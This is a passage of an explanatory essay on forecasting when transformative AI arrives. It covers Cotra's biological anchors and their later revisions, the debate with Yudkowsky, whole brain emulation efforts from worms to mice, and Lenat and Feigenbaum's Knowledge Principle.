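Small reductions in error can also have large effects on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes about 37 per cent of its attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it completes about 90 per cent. A forecaster therefore also needs a way to relate error to ability. Epoch AI later built a forecasting model called the Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws to estimate an upper limit on the compute needed for human-level performance. Cotra had also used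 scaling laws, but based the overall scale of the compute estimate on biology.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts when somebody could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, warned on its release that the numbers were "very much in flux". A transformative model need not be superhuman, since it might transform the economy without outperforming the best people at nearly everything.

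The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation went into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, which could be one person's childhood or the whole of evolution. She worked out six answers, called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report and show the compute needed with 2020 methods.

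| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as a person's learning up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
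| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. There are about a billion seconds in 32 years, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the speed Carlsmith thought was probably enough, would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Google's language model PaLM took more than that in 2022, and PaLM did not transform the economy. Cotra's median was 10,000 times higher than the brain's total, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

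The neural-network anchors have the most weight. They assume that the model does as much computation as a brain in each "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person would in a second. For a language model that is three or four words. The total is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A scaling law gives the number of examples from the number of parameters. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a business might mean waiting months to see whether a decision paid off. The long-horizon anchor is therefore 100,000 times as high as the short one, and Cotra regarded the horizon length as her largest source of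 uncertainty.

The genome anchor treats training as a search for something like the brain's inherited design, so it assumes feedback that takes years. The evolution anchor counts the compute used in evolution's whole search. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each had, on average, the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. Engineers can presumably search more efficiently than evolution did, so the resulting total is better treated as a generous upper bound than as an estimate of the compute they would need.

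### From the requirement to a date

Cotra then asked when anyone could pay for this much training. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected the compute needed to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

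Multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. Suppose that a transformative model needs ten billion times as much of it as today's best model had. This is the distance from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train, to the genome anchor. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 1.3-fold, the wait is:

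log(10¹⁰) ÷ log(5 × 1.3) ≈ 12.3 years

If efficiency grows threefold a year, it is:

log(10¹⁰) ÷ log(5 × 3) ≈ 8.5 years

As with Moravec's estimate, a tenfold error in the compute requirement would shift either answer by only about a year, so the choice of anchor matters much only if the candidate anchors differ by many powers of ten.

Cotra's trends were slower than those in the example and levelled off, so her dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when data or testing might hold developers back even if they could afford the compute. She also thought it was too pessimistic about the 2070s, because somebody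 would probably have found another route to transformative AI by then.

### Davidson's revision

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop to her model. In this loop, AI that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up that research, which leads to better AI that can do more of it.

To model this, Davidson divided the work into tasks and asked how much effective compute it would take to automate all of them, compared with the easiest 20 per cent. Astral Codex Ten explains that the 20 per cent mark had to fall between two figures. GPT-4, which took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the blog's estimate, was far from doing 20 per cent of jobs, and Cotra's median estimate for human-level AI was about 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson's central estimate was that automating all the tasks would take about 10,000 times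 as much effective compute as automating the easiest 20 per cent.

The revision moved the median to 2043 from 2053, the date usually quoted for Cotra's forecast in this comparison. The loop can speed up progress only once AI does a useful share of research, so the early years of the forecast still depended on the ordinary trends. Adding the loop would not correct any errors in those trends.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

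Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole method was unsound. He wrote his objection, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast people learn about intelligence, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the growth in computing power but almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky thought ignorance of any one of the three was enough to ruin the forecast.

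He also denied that the brain's computation indicates how much a machine would need. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a vast number of things at once to finish anything quickly. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another, and some problems need far less total work when each step can use the result of the last. Neurons are also noisy and use about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy. He compared the anchors to arguing that, because a brain uses 20 watts, AGI will arrive when computers can have 20 watts. That figure is correct but useless for forecasting, because brains and computers use power so differently.

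These are good reasons to think that a well-designed mind could run on less computation than a brain. But they all suggest that the true requirement is lower than the anchor, so the anchor could still be useful as an upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended it on that ground in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argued that Cotra's report gives a rough latest date for transformative AI, not an estimate of when it will actually arrive. If companies can afford to train a brain-sized network by some year, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper one, and a new kind of AI would only make it come sooner.

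Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive method works, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design could probably succeed, given decades for further invention. This was their main disagreement, because the brain's inefficiency is irrelevant if the method never reaches intelligence.

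Later models are much more capable than GPT-4, and most still use the transformer. That counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion, but it is an imperfect test because developers have also added long periods of reinforcement learning and much more inference compute. He was predicting what the methods of 2021 could do without those additions.

The two also argued about the record of AI forecasts. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which is what people have often predicted regardless of when they were writing. He called this Platt's Law, after the writer Charles Platt. Karnofsky replied that the data fit the law only loosely and that, after using Cotra's report, he put transformative AI about 40 years away. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 had been impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere in sight. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, Moravec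 will have been closer than people who ignored the question, but that is a low standard, and a forecast could meet it even if the brain estimate contributed nothing.

### The forecast after six years

In February 2026 Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. It relied on John Crox's earlier check of Davidson's model, which used Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about spending and hardware prices. They had left out the growing length of training runs, which raised total compute somewhat further. They had also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30 per cent a year when the measured figure was about 200 per cent.

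| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency from better algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 in the table is the total they expected divided by their figure for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms and the rest from physical compute. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030.

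Cotra had called this her weakest estimate, saying she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of programs that label images. In that study, a 2019 program needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a simple test like image labelling but cannot measure progress towards a model that does not exist yet.

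According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested the reverse. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the old image test, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier. Two critics had anticipated part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few numbers she had mostly guessed, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought her range of dates was too narrow because she had used single values for key rates.

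Alexander judged that Cotra had the right method and one badly wrong number, although he noted that she had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Critics replied the same month that he was too generous, because they thought Yudkowsky's forecasts had been much more accurate than Cotra's. They also thought that including an anchor based on nematodes should have made everyone doubt the other anchors. Alexander argued in defence that the extremes cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. This keeps the nematode anchor from distorting the median, but it does not show that the middle anchor is right, since that anchor also assumes that a brain's computation indicates how much a machine needs.

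The critics also objected that models had improved quickly since 2024 because developers had increased inference compute, letting models compute for longer before answering, and that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. They noted that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier GPT models had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander accepted that progress had sped up in 2024 but thought the change too small to count as a new kind of AI. The critics are right that Cotra's formula did not account for inference compute. But the improvement still came from using more compute, so their objection works better against her formula than against the compute camp.

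Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to when AGI arrived, because in October 2026 people still disagree about whether anyone has built it. Alexander instead compared Cotra's median with current forecasts, but several of those forecasters use models descended from hers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later model, GATE, both took their training requirement from her method. Agreement between a corrected version of Cotra's model and current forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

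The measurements support the forecast of how much compute will be available. Spending and hardware followed fairly predictable paths, and effective compute has been a useful measure of progress. The measurements do not test the estimate of how much compute is needed, since nobody has yet found out how much training a transformative model takes. A forecaster could keep Cotra's trends but base that estimate on the performance of current models instead of on the brain.

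Cotra's underestimate of software progress made her date later, whereas critics of compute-driven forecasts usually say that neglecting software makes the dates too early. Over ten years, threefold yearly gains in efficiency multiply to about 59,000, while yearly gains of 30 per cent multiply to about 14. Human ingenuity was a large part of progress, as Brooks had said it would be, and it made each unit of compute far more effective.

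Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency only for results that some method already reaches, because they compare how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach the same result. If no known method can produce an ability with any amount of compute, faster algorithmic progress on other tasks does not show when that ability will arrive. Cotra allowed for this in her model only by setting aside a 10 per cent probability that every anchor was much too low.

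## The argument from brain scanning

Forecasts based on compute assume that somebody will find the right software, and nobody has a unit for measuring how close anyone is to finding it. Brain scanning offers a way around this problem because every human brain already runs a general intelligence, and engineers might scan a brain in enough detail to run a copy on a computer.

Two arguments start from this idea. Supporters of whole brain emulation want to build a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. They claim that the model's builders don't need to understand intelligence at all. Kurzweil, in his reply to Lanier on Edge, expected scans to teach researchers the brain's methods, which they could then use in machines of their own design. His approach can use partial data, while emulation requires a nearly complete copy of the brain, but researchers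 following his approach have to work out the principles behind the data.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made the fullest case for emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They proposed that an emulation needs a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules for how each part changes. Anything that depends on those parts would then appear by itself. For example, if rhythmic activity across the brain helps to bind ideas together, an accurate model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders did not know what it was for. Similarly, someone who cannot read Arabic can copy out an Arabic novel, as long as they know which marks on the page matter.

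The main assumption is that below some level of detail, the brain's workings don't have to be modeled individually. Physicists can predict how a laser beam will behave without following each atom. They cannot do this with a turbulent fluid, where tiny eddies alter the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if the brain is like the fluid at every scale, emulation is infeasible. They also accepted that researchers need some understanding of how the brain functions to know what to record and how to test the result.

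Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation was easier to forecast than AI because it has a well-defined goal, while AI researchers have no clear measure of how far they are from success. Scanning resolution, the volume of tissue mapped and the cost per neuron can all be measured. If these measures cover everything an emulation needs, they would fix the weakest part of the compute argument.

### From a dead brain to a running model

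The process has six steps, most of which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe in detail:

1. **Preserve.** Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.
2. **Image.** Electron microscopes photograph every slice. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the pictures of a mouse brain fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. A human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much.
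3. **Trace.** Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons, so people check its work. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
4. **Assign behaviour.** Modellers choose numbers for each neuron and synapse, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. They need recordings from living brains to choose well.
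5. **Simulate.** A computer updates all the neurons, many times for each second of brain activity.
6. **Connect to a body.** The model receives signals from real or simulated senses and sends signals to muscles. Even walking depends on this loop, because the legs report back to the nervous system at every step.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect simulating the body to be a serious obstacle. They estimated that a complete human body would require around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, far less than most of their estimates for the brain.

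### How much compute an emulation needs

The compute needed depends on how much detail the model has to track. The roadmap gave an estimate for each level of detail, along with the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power. It extrapolated the price of supercomputers to get its optimistic dates and the price of ordinary computers to get its cautious ones.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes | Optimistic year | Cautious year |
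|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

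The third row, for instance, divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments:

10¹⁵ compartments × 1,000 operations per step × 10,000 steps per second = 10²² FLOP/s

Most of the workshop's participants thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between the firing of each neuron and the concentrations of small molecules. The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating voltages and currents is enough.

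Most of these figures are much higher than Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because he estimated the compute needed to match the brain's abilities by any method, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own method, including any steps that a good programmer would leave out.

The optimistic dates were too early. In 2020 a million dollars' worth of V100 chips had a rated speed of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the second row requires. At the rates of improvement that Epoch AI measured, closing that gap would take another 11 to 16 years, so the requirement would be met in the early or middle 2030s.

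Memory is now a bigger constraint than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes, while a leading chip holds 288 gigabytes. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) estimates that a mouse model would need about 20 such chips and a human model about 20,000, and expects the human model's chips to spend most of their time waiting for data.

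A team at Fudan University in China has already run a model of that size. In 2024 it simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of the brain's speed, for about five minutes of brain time. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, so the model did not copy any particular person's brain. Each simulated neuron also had only between a tenth and a fifth of the synapses it should have had.

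### What a wiring map leaves out

Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. Some synapses excite the next neuron and others inhibit it, so a modeller who gets the sign of a connection wrong could have one neuron exciting another that it inhibits in the brain. Electron microscopes reveal the shapes of cells but very little about the molecules that determine these properties.

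Neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread through the tissue and change how other neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi's team activated worm neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

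A connectome also records the brain at only one moment. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear as an animal learns, and a model without the rules for these changes could react but not form new memories. Researchers cannot get the rules by imaging the same synapses again a week later, because slicing the brain for imaging destroys it.

Recordings from living animals can supply some of what is missing. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time with enough resolution to tell them apart. Several models may fit even good recordings equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

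### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has been the obvious test since 1986, when White and colleagues published a map of its 302 neurons. The map took 15 years to make, combined slices from several worms, and listed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. According to Schons, one chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers have therefore had a wiring map and enough compute for roughly forty years, but nobody has emulated the worm.

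OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm's cells and body in detail. Its model can crawl, but it cannot yet follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few cell components, so the project borrowed many values from other species.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, goes further by modelling 136 of the neurons and connecting them to a body with 96 muscles, with sensory signals feeding back into the network. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. The modellers adjusted the synapses until the network reproduced recorded activity, so the fact that it matches those recordings fairly well is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be. They had checked the electrical behaviour of only five individual neurons against measurements. The model omits over half the nervous system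 and all behaviours other than moving towards the chemical.

The same year, Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the trend they found continues.

Defenders of emulation have a reasonable explanation for the delay. Schons points out that the worm's neurons are hard to record because it bends and twists faster than software can track them, and the best recordings cover only about half of them. The tools for activating chosen neurons with light did not exist for worms before 2005. The worm therefore shows that emulating even an animal with 302 neurons takes more than a complete map and fast enough computers, but it does not show that emulation is impossible.

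### The fly

The first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024 after 33 person-years of proofreading. Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model that year, with very few assumptions. They gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition. They then multiplied all the strengths by a single number, which they found by trial and error.

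Activity in the model's sugar-sensing neurons spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. These results are the best evidence that wiring alone can predict something about behaviour, because the model had hardly any adjustable parameters.

However, Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, sing, socialise or learn. Flies are also a favourable case for this method. Mineault explains that one fly's brain is much like another's and that wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning determines more of what happens in a mammal's cortex. A method that works for feeding in flies might therefore do much worse on a mouse.

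### The simulated flies of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Eon had connected the 2024 model by Shiu, who now works for the company, to a simulated body. The model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. In a video, the virtual insect walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

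Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly much more modestly as "still very much a work-in-progress". The brain model was already public. The link between brain and body was new, and Eon had not released it when The Decoder reported the claim. The link mattered because a fly's brain controls its legs through a nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a Substack post, asked how the brain model could have controlled the body when the model seemed to have no such cord. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, complained of "Science by Press Release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asked for agreed tests of success.

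An experiment published about two weeks later showed the problem with the video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a network based on a worm's connectome can control the body of a virtual fly. The researchers placed an adjustable network between the worm's wiring and the fly's legs, then trained it by reinforcement learning until the body walked. Worms have no legs, so their wiring cannot contain instructions for using six of them, and it was the adjustable network that had learned to walk. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife wrote that the paper's main purpose was to dispel Eon's "grandiose claims".

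The sphinx shows that realistic movement on a screen is no evidence that a brain model produced it, though it does not show that Eon's fly worked the same way. A better test would be to change particular connections in the model and check whether the virtual fly loses the same abilities as a real fly with the same damage.

A newer connectome, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord. In September 2026 people used it to make virtual flies that appeared to play the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find, and most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had learned one song and could not play others. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which made the fly's own wiring irrelevant. Having the nerve cord removes one obstacle to simulating the complete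 loop with the fly's own wiring, but Mineault thinks getting it to work is still a research problem.

### The mouse and the cost of a map

The largest dense map of mammalian brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and the MICrONS project published it in 2025. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up about 0.2 per cent of the brain. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The project also recorded activity in the tissue before slicing it, so researchers can compare what cells did with how they connect. Nobody has a model of a whole mouse brain to test the way Shiu's team tested its model of the fly brain. Existing models cover regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons that the Allen Institute mentions in a May 2026 article, and modellers fill in much of the wiring from statistical rules.

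In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a connectome of the whole mouse brain. Schons reports its figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours because it is much larger and more branched. At that rate, proofreading the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours.

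Automated tracing has greatly lowered this estimate. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that learned from thousands of checked neurons what a real neuron looks like and rejects implausible joins. Schons says that it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. That would reduce the proofreading cost in the Wellcome figures to between about $90 million and $260 million, roughly the same as the cost of imaging. Other groups are making neurons easier to tell apart by swelling the tissue up to twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, and by labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins. Schons now thinks that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is still a projection, because nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Researchers have imaged whole mouse brains in swollen tissue,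 but at a lower resolution than electron microscopes give.

The cost per neuron has also fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 for the original worm and $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 by 2030, and treats $1 billion as the budget for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets work out at roughly $14 per mouse neuron and $1.20 per human neuron. Schons also considers a budget of $1 billion for the human brain, which would allow about one cent per neuron. The trend line is based on animals with small neurons, so it makes a mouse connectome look closer than it is. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron without the new methods.

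### Why data is the main barrier

A cheap connectome would still lack the information that modellers need to specify how each neuron behaves. For this reason, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. It estimates that the capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, which is about thirtyfold per decade.

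According to Schons, researchers can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. He estimates that recording the whole mouse brain properly would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. If recording capacity grows fivefold per decade, reaching that rate would take about 40 years, and reaching the rate needed for a human brain would take about 85. Even this may be optimistic, because light does not reach deep into brain tissue and electrodes damage it.

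Researchers therefore hope to predict what a neuron does from its shape, its connections and its molecules, all of which they can measure in dead tissue. They would learn to do this in small animals, whose living brains they can also record, and then apply the method to larger ones. In the most advanced attempt, researchers have recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged its brain. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from a fish larva will hold for a mouse or a person.

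### Reading principles off a brain

Kurzweil's approach would need much less of this data if researchers could identify the brain's methods from a partial record. He gave the example of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. A speech recogniser that used those models as its first stage could pick out one speaker from background noise. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

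Mineault describes another example from the fly connectome, a ring of neurons that works as the fly's compass. When the fly turns, the connections move a patch of activity round the ring by a matching amount. An engineer could build the same device without copying a fly's brain.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether to expect this kind of success in general. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that has about 3,500 transistors and that engineers understand completely. They simulated it running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and could record every transistor at every moment, which is better data than any neuroscientist has had from a brain.

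Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors did simple jobs that one game happened to need and the others did not, but a similar result in a brain might look like the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* cell. They also looked for patterns in how the transistors switched on and off together. They found plenty of structure, but it did not lead them to an engineer's account of how the chip processes information.

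This is strong evidence that better recordings alone won't reveal the brain's principles. It is weaker evidence that nobody can find them, because engineers designed the chip and its parts work very differently from neurons. The fly's compass was also easier to understand than most brain circuits, since researchers could guess its function from its shape and check the guess as the fly turned. Nobody knows what shape to look for in the circuits behind planning or mathematics.

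The same study gives emulation some support. Enthusiasts built the simulated chip by photographing a real one and tracing its wiring. They got it to run the games correctly without first analysing its activity. Copying worked because engineers already knew the simple rule that every transistor follows. Neurons come in many types, and nobody knows the rules for most of them well enough to simulate them.

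### What scanning still requires, and when

Emulation would not require a theory of intelligence, but it would require a great deal of knowledge about neurons. The copyist of the Arabic novel can ignore the plot but must know that the dots above and below the letters change the words. Neuroscientists do not yet know which of the brain's details matter in the way the dots do and which can be ignored, like the grain of the paper. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central, unresolved question and think that only experiments can answer it. The units that made emulation look easy to forecast measure the brain's wiring and do not measure how much neuroscientists know about which details matter.

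Researchers in the field do not expect human emulation soon. Schons thinks that an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay human emulation to as late as the 2090s. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, says that human emulation is probably a few decades away. Eon, by contrast, plans to emulate a mouse within two years, though it has not shown that it can emulate a fly.

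More money could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But Schons doubts that better AI would speed up every stage, because technicians still have to preserve, cut and image physical tissue.

He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any one person. It would think like an ordinary human, though perhaps much more slowly at first. To get superhuman AI from it, engineers would have to run it faster, run many copies together or improve its design. Improving the design would require the understanding of intelligence that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

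## The argument from accumulated knowledge

An emulated brain would contain whatever its owner had learned. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wanted to give a machine the same kind of knowledge by writing it down. Their 1987 paper, expanded in 1991, argues for a principle and makes a forecast, with a budget and a timetable.

### The Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly among what looks like an immense number of possibilities. A program can do this by searching very fast, or by knowing enough to skip most of the search. Their Knowledge Principle states that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", which includes methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. They emphasized specific knowledge because they thought general methods do not narrow the search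 enough in any one field. For example, a plumber who has repaired a hundred boilers of one make checks the valve that usually fails, instead of checking everything as a clever beginner would have to.

Much of Lenat and Feigenbaum's evidence came from expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules collected from specialists. Mycin, which advised doctors on infections, used a very simple method, working backwards through every relevant rule. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that for many practical tasks, 50 to 1,000 rules made a program as good as a typical practitioner, and that about doubling the number of rules brought it most of the way to handling the rare cases that only experts know.

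They claimed that strategies for reasoning are just more knowledge, so no undiscovered control structure is needed. They imagined a program that picks one strategy, monitors its progress and switches to another based on other knowledge it has. This claim goes further than the Knowledge Principle, because a machine could owe most of its competence to knowledge and still need a new design to acquire or use that knowledge.

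### Dendral

Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules. A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind but not how they are joined. For C₂₀H₄₃N, which has 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, each kind of knowledge they added left fewer structures to consider:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
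|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance readings | 1 |

A blind search would have to run about 43 million times faster to get the same gain from hardware. That is about 25 doublings, or 50 years of progress if computers double in speed every two years. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that somebody might build a machine with 43 million processors by 1995, but researchers in 1965 could already ask chemists how they avoided the search.

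The table shows that knowledge can replace a great deal of computation, but not all of the reduction came from the rules. The last row cuts the candidates by a factor of a million, while the three rows before it together cut them by a factor of only 40. The rules in the last row interpret a measurement of the particular sample, so a chemist who knew all the rules but lacked the measurement would still have had a million candidates. A faster machine without any chemistry would have listed the 43 million structures sooner, but it would have had no way to identify the right one.

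### Constant factors and exponents

Lenat and Feigenbaum preferred knowledge to speed because search time often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as it does when a chess program looks further ahead. Faster hardware only divides that time by a constant, while knowledge can reduce the exponent.

Suppose a program has 10 choices at every step and can examine a million sequences of choices. It can look six steps ahead, because 10⁶ is a million. On a machine a thousand times faster, it can look nine steps ahead. If knowledge rules out all but three of the choices at each step, the program can look 12 steps ahead on the original machine, because 3¹² is about 531,000. Each further step then multiplies the number of sequences by 3 instead of 10, so the advantage grows with the length of the problem.

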